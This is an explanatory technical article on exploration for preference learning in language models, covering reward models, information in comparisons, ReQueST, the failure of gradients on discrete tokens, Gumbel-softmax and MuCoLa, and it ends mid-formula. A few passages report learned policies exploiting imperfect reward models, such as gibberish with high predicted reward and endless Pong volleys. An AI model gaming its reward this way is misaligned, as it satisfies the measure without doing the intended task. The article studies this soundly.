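# Exploration methods for generating novel text from language models

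## What is exploration in text, and why does preference data need it?

In machine learning, exploration means trying an option to learn from the result, even when another option looks better. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, this means producing or choosing responses for the information they provide, beyond what the model would usually produce.

Developers need exploration mainly when they want a model to learn what people prefer. They show a person two answers to the same request, record which one the person picks, and train a second network to predict such picks. If the two answers say essentially the same thing, the pick provides almost no information. Ordinary sampling from a language model produces many such pairs, which wastes the time of the people who label them.

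### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used GPT-2, an early model from the company OpenAI, whose vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

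P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The distribution becomes flatter as T rises. Ziegler and colleagues kept T below 1 in all their experiments because it improved the samples, but a lower temperature also makes two samples for the same prompt more alike.

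To produce a response, the program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, computes new logits and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Some systems restrict each draw to the K most likely tokens. With K = 1, the same prompt always gives the same response. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used K = 1 to test their models but K = 5 to produce pairs of responses for comparison, so that the two would differ enough for a choice between them to be informative.

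The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A language model, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt, is called a policy. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

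Any particular wording is rare, so in practice the kind of response matters more. Suppose, for example, that the policy gives a total probability of one in a million to all answers that question the premise of the request. A batch of a hundred samples will then almost never contain one, however much raters would have liked it. The amount of probability that the sampling distribution gives to the responses that matter is called coverage.

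### From comparisons to a reward model

Language models now learn from comparisons using a method that goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds and indicated which showed the better behaviour, which people find easier than giving consistent scores. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of work, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to score with a hand-written rule.

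That system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and a learning algorithm adjusted it towards behaviour with a higher predicted reward. The second selected pairs of clips of that behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third used supervised learning to fit the reward model, a network that scores behaviour as raters would, to all the answers so far.

What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

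P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues added a correction for human error, a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people slip at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

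Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predictions. The data constrain only the differences in reward between responses, so the reward model cannot learn from them how to score a quality that never differs between the two responses in a pair.

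Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to text. Their raters saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best, and the reward model learned from those picks. For matters of style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, 5,000 comparisons gave good results. For summaries they collected up to 60,000. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well. The score was

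R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

with π the policy in training, ρ the original language model and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. On average the penalty equals β times the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far π has moved from ρ. It keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model has seen labels, and it discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one response. The whole procedure now goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

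### How much one comparison can teach

Statistics has an exact measure for this, at least in a simplified case. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, assume that the reward is linear in some features: each response has a list of numbers φ that describes it, and its reward is w·φ for an unknown list of weights w. In practice φ is what the network computes just before its final layer. Write d = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature difference and p = σ(w·d) for the chance that A wins. Let h be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w is then (h − p)d. Its average is zero, and its covariance is

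I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

which is the Fisher information of the comparison. The outer product d dᵀ is a square table that holds the product of every entry of d with every other. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and with enough of them the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. More information means smaller errors.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0475 when p = 0.95. For the same feature difference, a learner therefore needs more than five lopsided comparisons to get as much information as one even comparison gives. Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

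The other factor is quadratic in d, so halving the feature difference (at the same p) quarters the information. For two identical alternatives it is exactly zero, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes. With a single feature of weight 1, the formula gives these values:

| Feature difference d | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information |
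|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The peak lies near a difference of 2.4. Near-copies and foregone conclusions both yield around one per cent of it, or less.

With many features, two answers can differ greatly and still have similar overall rewards, which avoids the need for a compromise. For example, one answer may be brief and correct while the other is thorough but contains a small error. Then d is large while p stays near one half, and the rater's choice shows how people trade thoroughness against accuracy. A choice between two near-copies looks the same in the records but provides almost no information, because d is small. Each comparison also provides information only about the direction of its own d. A thousand pairs that differ only in length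 will show how much raters care about length but not how much they care about accuracy, so the collection needs variety across pairs as well as within them.

Real reward models are more complicated. Their features change during training, and p depends on the weights that the learner is trying to find, so Shen and colleagues have to use the current estimate. But the pattern is easy to recognise in text. Asghari and colleagues asked a model whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative in sentiment, and sampled sixteen responses. A rater given "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." from these would have nothing to decide, whereas a rater given "positive" and "Neutral." would have to choose between two different answers.

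Human raters also have trouble choosing between similar outputs. Ziegler and colleagues report that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training data and had no clear right answer. When they labelled sets of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

There is also an argument for keeping the responses in a pair fairly similar. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how one experimenter spent more than 40 hours listening to and rating some 7,400 pairs of machine-made tunes, with no gain. In a blind test at the end, the trained model's tunes won only 93 of 210 comparisons. The experimenter suspected that the tunes in each pair had too little in common. Two continuations of the same long opening differ in fewer respects, so a preference between them is easier to interpret, much as a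 study of identical twins needs fewer subjects than a study of strangers. The experimenter also suspected too few ratings and badly chosen settings, and no experiment separated these causes. Shen and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way. When an algorithm chose the pairs, comparing responses to different prompts made each label more useful. The argument for similarity is plausible when there are few labels, because a model can't tell which of many differences decided a comparison. But similarity doesn't help when the responses differ only in a way that raters don't care about.

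### Where exploration can happen

A developer can add exploration when the policy generates candidates, when an algorithm chooses which candidates to send to raters, or when the policy is trained. Published methods often combine these, so it helps to know which one produced a reported gain.

Raters can only choose among the texts a model generates. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained ended up copying whole sentences from their sources, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. One of their explanations is that the original model was accurate mainly when it copied, so training reinforced copying. They judged only 6 of 30 summaries from that model to be accurate on each dataset. If accurate paraphrases hardly ever appear among the samples, raters can rarely choose one. This scarcity can't fully explain the copying, because raters also preferred the copies to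 summaries written by people, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check.

Exploration is easiest to add when choosing which candidate responses to send to a rater, because the language model doesn't have to change. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing. In passive exploration, the usual practice, the model draws two different responses and both go to the rater. In their version of active exploration, the model draws 100 candidates and an algorithm uses earlier feedback to pick two. The language model stayed fixed, so any gain came from how the pairs were chosen. The best rule used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty and needed far fewer queries than passive exploration, though the raters were simulated. Christiano and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder rule on robots and games, favouring pairs on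 which several reward models disagreed, and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking at random. Such rules also can't help if all the candidates make the same point.

Training a policy changes the candidates it later produces. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and it received no labels on the resulting odd behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting new labels during training helped with summaries, where raters preferred the resulting policy about two times in three, but made no difference for style.

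Training can also encourage variety directly. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied, because a shifting reward estimate could otherwise leave the policy exploring too little. Without some pressure towards variety, policies tend to settle on a few similar responses, which is called mode collapse. In the music project, a training run could take a day and typically ended in variants of one repetitive tune, so the rater had only one new thing to correct.

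Asghari and colleagues, again using a model in place of raters, compared algorithms to separate the effect of updating the policy from the effect of choosing pairs. One algorithm updates the policy after every batch of 64 prompts and draws each pair at random from sixteen samples. Another does the same but picks the pair about which the reward model is least certain. Both did much better than a method that takes all its responses from the original policy, and the second did best.

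### Novelty and randomness

Random text is easy to generate. At a high enough temperature, every token is about equally likely, so practically every response is new. But these responses are useless for comparison, because they almost always lose to a coherent answer, which makes p(1 − p) tiny, and raters have no reason to prefer one random string over another.

Milder randomness has a less obvious defect, which is that it changes wording more readily than content. Asghari and colleagues show two sampled answers to a question about Executive Order 6102, the 1933 US order against hoarding gold. One refers to the "main rationale behind" the order and the other to the "main reason for" it. The answers are identical after that, so a rater has no difference in content on which to base a preference.

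A response is usefully novel if the policy seldom produces responses of its kind, it is coherent enough to have some chance of winning, and it differs from its rival in a way that raters might care about. Dwaracherla and colleagues are optimistic that a model might generate millions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and that people could recognise that idea even though none of them would have come up with it, because rating is easier than inventing. This requires the ingenious idea to be in the sample. If the policy gives such ideas a probability of one in a million, plain sampling needs about a million draws to produce one, and some method still has to select it before a rater can see it.

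## Why does gradient-based exploration work in continuous spaces but not on tokens?

If examples consist of continuous numbers, such as positions or steering angles, a learner can construct an unusual example instead of relying on sampling to produce one. It starts from an existing example and computes the gradient of a usefulness score, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each number. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

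*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to learn what a person wants from an agent, with a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The paper illustrates the need for the method with a train that can switch tracks. Suppose the training data contain only situations in which one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. A driver who minimises deaths and a driver who refuses to redirect harm onto anyone would then act alike, so no number of labels on these situations will show which values a driver has. To tell them apart, the learner has to construct a situation with people on both tracks and more of them on the current one.

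### How ReQueST constructs a question

ReQueST first runs random policies in the training environment to collect trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It trains a network on these to predict how likely each starting state is and how likely each next state is after an action. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory τ gives its likelihood, p(τ). When the states are images, another network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The space of these lists is called the latent space. It has 32 dimensions for the video game Car Racing, whereas an image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values.

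The reward model is an ensemble of four networks. Each network classifies a trajectory step as good, unsafe or neutral, and each class has a fixed reward. All four train on the same labels but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where labels are plentiful and can disagree elsewhere.

An acquisition function J(τ) then scores how useful it would be to have a trajectory labelled. The ideal score would be the resulting improvement in the agent's performance, which is too hard to compute in problems of this size. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes, and the Car Racing queries show what each one looks for:

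| J increases with | Purpose | Typical query in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Get labels that will change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
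| Distance from labelled trajectories | Cover more of the space | The car stands still |

For disagreement, J is the average KL divergence between each network's class probabilities and the ensemble mean. Suppose there are two classes and two networks, one of which gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the score is 0.37 nats. If both networks give 0.5, the mean is still 0.5 but the score is zero. The score therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would reduce, and excludes cases where every network gives the classes equal probabilities.

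For each of the four functions, ReQueST constructs the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

by gradient ascent on the latent states and the actions. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between information and realism. At λ = 0 the optimiser may produce trajectories that could never happen and that the person cannot interpret. At a high λ it stays close to ordinary behaviour and finds little that is new. The person labels every step of the four trajectories, the ensemble trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle starts again.

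### What the construction achieved

In one navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. It always started in the lower left corner of a square during training, far from the trap, and in the upper right corner during testing, close to it. Two baselines were limited to feedback on states that a policy visited during training. One policy acted at random, and the other maximised the current reward model, much as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Both policies rarely came near the trap. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

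The queries also exposed an error in the reward model before any agent could act on it. The initial demonstrations contained neutral states in the lower left and good states farther up and to the right, so the model extrapolated that the area beyond the goal was also good. Gradient ascent on predicted reward therefore produced queries in the upper right corner, and labeling them neutral corrected the model.

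The comparison favoured ReQueST, though. The users were programs that labelled states by the true reward, and Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task as a sanity check in which freely constructed queries should win. With λ = 0, each query showed a single jump from the starting corner to anywhere on the map, although the agent can move at most a hundredth of the square's side in one step. The simulated users could still label these queries because the labels depended only on where the jump ended. When training and test started in the same place, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

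Car Racing is the harder test because its states are images. Free optimisation produced incomprehensible queries there, even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real state, and they got the best results when the learned dynamics determined every later state, which they label λ = ∞. Under these restrictions ReQueST still beat the baselines, mainly because the baselines' queries were repetitive and seldom showed the car off the road. It also did significantly better than random draws from the same generative model, so the acquisition functions contributed to the improvement.

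A third test, on handwritten digits, showed a weakness in the novelty score. Two examples can be far apart in latent space without differing in a way that matters to a person. The constructed images were far from the labelled ones but kept showing the same few digits. They helped at first but later reduced efficiency.

### Constructed comparisons before and after ReQueST

In ReQueST, a person labels single trajectories. The earlier *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) constructs pairs of trajectories for a person to compare. Its algorithm keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about the person's reward function and builds the pair for which the person's answer should remove the largest volume of hypotheses. In simulated driving, it converged faster than methods that did not choose or did not construct their questions, and a study with people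 followed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this method can find questions by gradient-based optimisation in the space of trajectories.

Constructing questions has drawbacks in continuous spaces too. Each question takes time to compute, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) proposes generating questions in batches to balance that time against the number of questions. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that an objective based only on information does not directly favor realistic trajectories. It therefore shows pairs of trajectories, each optimal under some candidate reward function, so that both at least look purposeful.

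A recent method shows how directly continuous construction can work. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, represent a person's taste as a point w in a space of items and assume that the person prefers whichever item is closer to w. Earlier answers give an estimate μ of that point and a covariance that describes the remaining uncertainty. The best pair is then approximately

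p = μ + r v and q = μ − r v,

where v is the direction in which w is most uncertain. Because μ lies halfway between the two items, the answers are equally likely. The distance r has to be moderate, because the method assumes that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have little in common. A one-dimensional search finds r. In simulations, Nadagouda and colleagues used such pairs to tune the controller of a wheeled robot and got lower tracking errors than with random pairs, and errors as low as or lower than with the best pairs from a pool.

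Gradient-based exploration relies on every point the optimiser reaches being a possible item. A steering angle of 10.3 degrees is as valid as one of 10 degrees, and a slightly different angle has slightly different consequences.

### Why a token has no small change

The numbers assigned to tokens are only labels. Token 1,235 need not resemble token 1,234, and there is no token between them. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains the problem by comparing text with images. Image generators often train against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and that network's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to make an image more realistic. If a token is changed slightly in the same way, the result probably doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary.

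Gradients can't pass from the reward back through token selection, because a small change in the logits usually leaves the selected token unchanged. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the program always picks the largest, raising the second logit to 1.3 or 1.9 doesn't change the choice, but the choice switches abruptly once that logit passes 2. The selected token is therefore a piecewise constant function of the logits, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch. Random sampling has the same problem. With these logits, a sampler can draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. If the draw is 0.5, a small change in the logits moves the boundaries slightly, but the sampler still picks the first token.

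A network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers stored in one row of a table. Every later step is differentiable, so a gradient exists with respect to the embedding. Looking up a row by its number is not differentiable, but *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, describes an equivalent operation that is. It represents the token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's position and zeros everywhere else, and multiplies this vector by the table. The result is the same row, and the multiplication has a gradient with respect to every entry of the vector, including the zeros.

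However, this gradient points towards a mixture of tokens. *Learning to Repair Software Vulnerabilities with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes real tokens as the corners of a simplex, with vectors of probabilities inside it. For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle, and a vector such as (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) is a point inside it that corresponds to no token. A reward model can compute a score for this point, but it has never been trained on labels for such points because raters can't read them. Some methods, such as Gumbel-softmax and Langevin sampling, deliberately work with these in-between points and convert the result to text later.

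### An example with three tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, −1 and 3. The reward of a point x is 2x − x², and the current text is A. The slope of the reward is 2 − 2x, which is 2 at A, so gradient ascent moves right. It stops at x = 1, where the slope is zero and the reward is 1.

No token lies at 1. The nearest is A, at a distance of 1, while C is at a distance of 2. Rounding therefore returns the text to A, where the reward is 0, no better than at the start. If the program rounds after every small step, it never leaves A. If a step is long enough to pass 1.5, the midpoint between A and C, rounding moves the text to C, where the reward is lower than at A.

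Another approach is to use the slope to score whole replacements. Researchers call this method HotFlip, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives its formula. The estimated change from replacing token v with token w is

(E(w) − E(v)) · g,

where E is the embedding and g is the gradient at the current token. In the example this gives:

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change from A | True change from A |
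|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| C | 3 | +6 | −3 |

The estimate is highest for C, although C is no better than B. It omits the curvature term −x², so its error is 1 for B and 9 for C. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, searches only a small neighbourhood of tokens because such estimates are most accurate near the reference point. This reduces the error but also excludes the distant tokens that exploration might need.

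Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks its estimates instead. As *ADAPT* describes it, the algorithm uses the gradient to choose candidate swaps, runs the network on each one and keeps the best. In the example, it would compute C's true reward, correctly reject C and stay with A. For a response of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, one backward pass gives about a million slopes, far too many to check one by one, so the search depends on a good shortlist. If the example had a fourth token, D, at 1.2, its true reward would be 0.96, the best in the vocabulary, but its estimated change would be 2.4, well below C's 6. A shortlist of one would therefore contain C and miss D.

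D also shows that the problem is the gaps between tokens in a real vocabulary, not the number of tokens. Rounding would do little harm if the vocabulary had a token close to every point that gradient ascent might reach. The gradient contains no information about where the gaps are.

### Several tokens at once

The estimate for each token assumes that the other tokens stay the same, but words change one another's meaning. Suppose the current response is "The story is true" and raters would prefer a denial. Replacing "is" with "isn't" or "true" with "false" produces one, but making both replacements gives "The story isn't false", which affirms the story again. Two replacements can also help only when made together. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles" one word at a time, a search has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", so if it accepts only improvements, it will stay at "New York".

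The optimiser may also maximise its objective by producing text that nobody can judge. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes how training against a learned reward can end in gibberish with a high predicted score. The first few rejections by raters could correct the reward model, as the labels in the upper right corner did in the navigation task. After that, comparing such strings is as uninformative as comparing random text.

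ReQueST used the term λ log p to discourage unrealistic queries, and this term carries over easily to text. A language model assigns a probability to every string, so a developer can compute J(y) + λ log ρ(y) for any response y, where ρ is the original language model. In Car Racing, by contrast, the model of the environment was itself hard to learn. Finding the response that maximises the sum is still difficult for text because the likelihood term, like J, depends on discrete tokens, so its gradient has the same defects. Reddy and colleagues mention that a gradient-free optimiser could replace theirs where the model is not differentiable. The simplest one for text draws many candidates from the policy and keeps those with the highest J, so the learner still sees only what the policy already produces.

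### Finding the nearest real response

Treating a whole response as a point in space avoids searching over tokens, but the chosen point must still be turned into text. Nadagouda and colleagues tried their method on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A language model converted each summary, together with its post, into an embedding, which they reduced to 128 numbers. Their formula gives an ideal pair of points, but the experiment included no way to write summaries for those points, so the method had to choose among the pairs already in the dataset.

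Replacing each ideal point with the nearest existing item can make the comparison less informative. Suppose the ideal points in two dimensions are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), because the learner is uncertain about the first dimension. The nearest available summaries might be at (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), each 1 away from its ideal point. This pair differs twice as much in the second dimension as in the first, so the rater's answer is mostly about the second dimension, which the learner did not need to ask about. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore look for pairs whose midpoint and difference both match those of the ideal pair, and then compute the information only for the most promising ones. On the summaries, this was about as accurate as evaluating the whole pool and took much less computing time, but raters still saw only text already in the dataset.

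Gleave and Irving also selected from existing pairs of summaries, and they warn that this may underestimate active learning, because newly constructed pairs could be more informative than any in the pool. This is plausible, and the continuous experiments support it when test conditions differ from training. Getting the same benefit for text would require a way to construct such pairs.

### Gradients with respect to the model

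The gradients so far describe how a score would change if the text changed. Training a policy needs the gradient with respect to its parameters θ, the weights of the network, and this one remains available. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses,

Σ_y π(y) r(y),

where π(y) depends on θ. Each response is discrete, but its probability changes smoothly with θ. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the sum is

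Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so it can be estimated by sampling responses, scoring them, and averaging ∇log π(y) weighted by the reward. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It doesn't require differentiating the reward r, so r can be a score assigned by a person.

If the three tokens A, B and C are equally likely, their rewards of 0, −3 and −3 have a mean of −2. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times its reward minus the mean reward, or 1/3 × (reward + 2). This is 0.67 for A and −0.33 for each of the others, so training shifts probability to A, the best token. The score-function estimator uses only the rewards of actual tokens, so it avoids the mistake of the embedding gradient, which pointed from A towards C.

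But this estimator learns only from responses the policy has sampled, so it can reinforce a discovery only after sampling has made it. Consider again a kind of response with a probability of one in a million, and suppose it earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. If this kind had its own logit, the true derivative would be about 0.000001. A batch of 100 samples misses it 99.99% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly zero. In the remaining batches the estimate is about 0.01, which is ten thousand times too large. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average is correct, but there is roughly a 90% chance that every estimate in a run of 1,000 batches is zero.

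Yu and colleagues applied this estimator to text, with rewards from a network that judged whether a passage looked real. The network scored only complete passages, so to value a token in the middle, they let the policy finish the passage several times and averaged the scores. They also had to train the policy on real text first. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) explains that a policy starting from scratch produces mostly gibberish with zero reward, which provides no signal for the update. Pretrained language models have largely removed that obstacle, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale when a kind of good answer is rare.

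The standard training of language models on a reward resembles ReQueST more closely than it first appears. The average of the penalised score that Ziegler and colleagues used, with its constant β, equals

E[r(y) + β log ρ(y)] + β H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The bracket is ReQueST's objective for predicted reward, with β in the place of λ. ReQueST climbs it by changing the example directly. A language model's developer can only change the policy and sample again.

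This indirect route can still reach new text in stages. Because responses share parameters, an update that makes one more likely usually affects similar responses too, and one of these may appear in the next batch. But each stage needs its own reward, and a rewarding answer unlike anything in the samples may never come up. Guo and colleagues reduce the dependence on the policy's own samples by using a different algorithm, which can also learn from text written by people or other models. The new text then comes from outside the policy, and the reward determines how much of it the policy learns to produce.

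## Can text be made continuous so that gradients work again?

The failed music project in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* led to an early proposal for optimising text directly. After about 23 rounds of training and rating between November 2019 and January 2020, the experimenter blamed the failure partly on reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error. The reward model is a neural network, so its gradient shows how to change its input to raise the score, but reinforcement learning doesn't use that gradient.

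The proposal optimizes tunes directly instead of training a policy to generate them. A program converts a tune into embeddings, then uses gradient ascent to adjust them towards a higher reward while keeping the reward model's weights fixed. It stops after a set number of steps, or once the average reward exceeds that of the previous collection of tunes. People rate the results, the reward model trains on the ratings, and the cycle repeats. If gradient ascent is too slow for everyday use, a language model can learn to imitate the improved tunes.

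The experimenter expected this to help exploration. A policy that has found one tune with the maximum reward cannot raise its reward by finding another, so each training run had exposed only about one error in the reward model. Eleven ascents from different random starts would probably end in several different tunes and expose several errors. The experimenter never tested this, and thought the optimised embeddings might not convert back into sensible text, a problem that had affected attempts to visualise what the text models BERT and T5 respond to. The page adds that a 2023 experiment applying an estimator called straight-through Gumbel-softmax to a small GPT model "seems to work".

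### Soft tokens

Gumbel-softmax relaxes the choice of token. Adding independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the logits and taking the largest sum gives an exact sample from the softmax probabilities. Taking the largest has no useful gradient, so the relaxation replaces it with another softmax:

S = softmax((z + G) / τ)

Here z is the vector of logits, G is the noise and τ is a temperature. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the noise is 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2. The sums are 2.3, 1.9 and −0.2, so ordinary sampling picks the first token. At τ = 1 the soft token is a mixture with weights of about 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05. At τ = 0.1 the weights are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.

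*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) presents the soft token as a differentiable stand-in for the real one. If f is the reward, the gradient with respect to the logits is

∂f(S)/∂S · ∂S/∂z.

This is correct on average for the relaxed problem but biased for the original one, as *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) points out. The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Tokens A, B and C have embeddings 0, −1 and 3, and a point x earns a reward of 2x − x². A mixture of two thirds A and one third C lies at 1 and earns the highest possible reward, 1, but a policy that picks A or C with those same probabilities earns −1 on average.

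The straight-through version avoids scoring mixtures. It gives the reward model the real token D and uses the soft token only to compute the gradient:

∂f(D)/∂D · ∂S/∂z

The reward model then sees only text of the kind it trained on. But the estimate uses the slope at one token to predict what would happen at another. If A, B and C are equally likely, a simple straight-through estimator with τ = 1 and no noise in the soft token gives these averages:

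| Token | True reward | True gradient for its logit | Straight-through average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| B | −3 | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| C | −3 | −0.33 | +0.52 |

Training on these estimates would make the best token less likely and favour C, which is tied for worst.

With Gumbel noise in the soft token, lowering the temperature τ reduces the bias but raises the variance, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026). *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes the same trade-off for the fully soft estimator. The variance rises because a nearly hard token changes only when the two largest sums of logit and noise are almost equal. At τ = 0.01, most draws give a gradient close to zero, but the rare draws where those sums are almost equal give a very large one.

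*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues that some straight-through bias can remain however small τ becomes. Near-ties explain both findings. When two tokens almost tie, each is the real token about half the time, so the estimator averages the slopes at the two tokens and multiplies by the distance between them. The result is the exact difference in reward if the reward is quadratic, as in the example. A reward model's output can vary in any way between two tokens, so the estimate may remain wrong for real text.

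These estimators do have one advantage over the score-function estimator, which provides no information about a rare response until the policy samples it. A single draw gives them a slope for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the policy has never produced. The slope may point in the wrong direction, but a search can use it as a starting point.

### Gradient steps during generation

Other methods leave the language model's weights unchanged and use gradients during generation. PPLM, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, adjusts the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between the input and the logits. Before each new token, PPLM shifts these states to raise the score from a second network, such as a classifier for positive sentiment, while keeping the text probable under GPT-2. It then samples the token from the new probabilities, so the output always consists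 of real tokens.

PPLM works from left to right, though, and a classifier may not be able to judge a response from its opening. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) raises this objection to left-to-right control in general, and also argues that changing the probabilities at each token distorts the language model's own distribution. Its alternative, MuCoLa, revises all positions at once.

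COLD, a slightly earlier method, also revises the whole response. It stores a vector of logits for each position, changes these vectors with gradients and noise, and then converts them to text. Each vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so the vectors take up a lot of memory. When Kumar and colleagues tried vectors of this size, they ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens, even on their largest graphics processor. MuCoLa stores an embedding for each position instead, which let them generate up to 500 tokens.

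### How MuCoLa works

MuCoLa starts with a fixed number of random token embeddings. The developer supplies a language model P and one or more differentiable functions fᵢ, each of which must stay below a threshold εᵢ. For example, f might be the probability of toxicity according to a classifier, with a threshold of 0.01. MuCoLa combines these into an energy, which it tries to lower:

E(y) = −log P(y) + Σᵢ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ)

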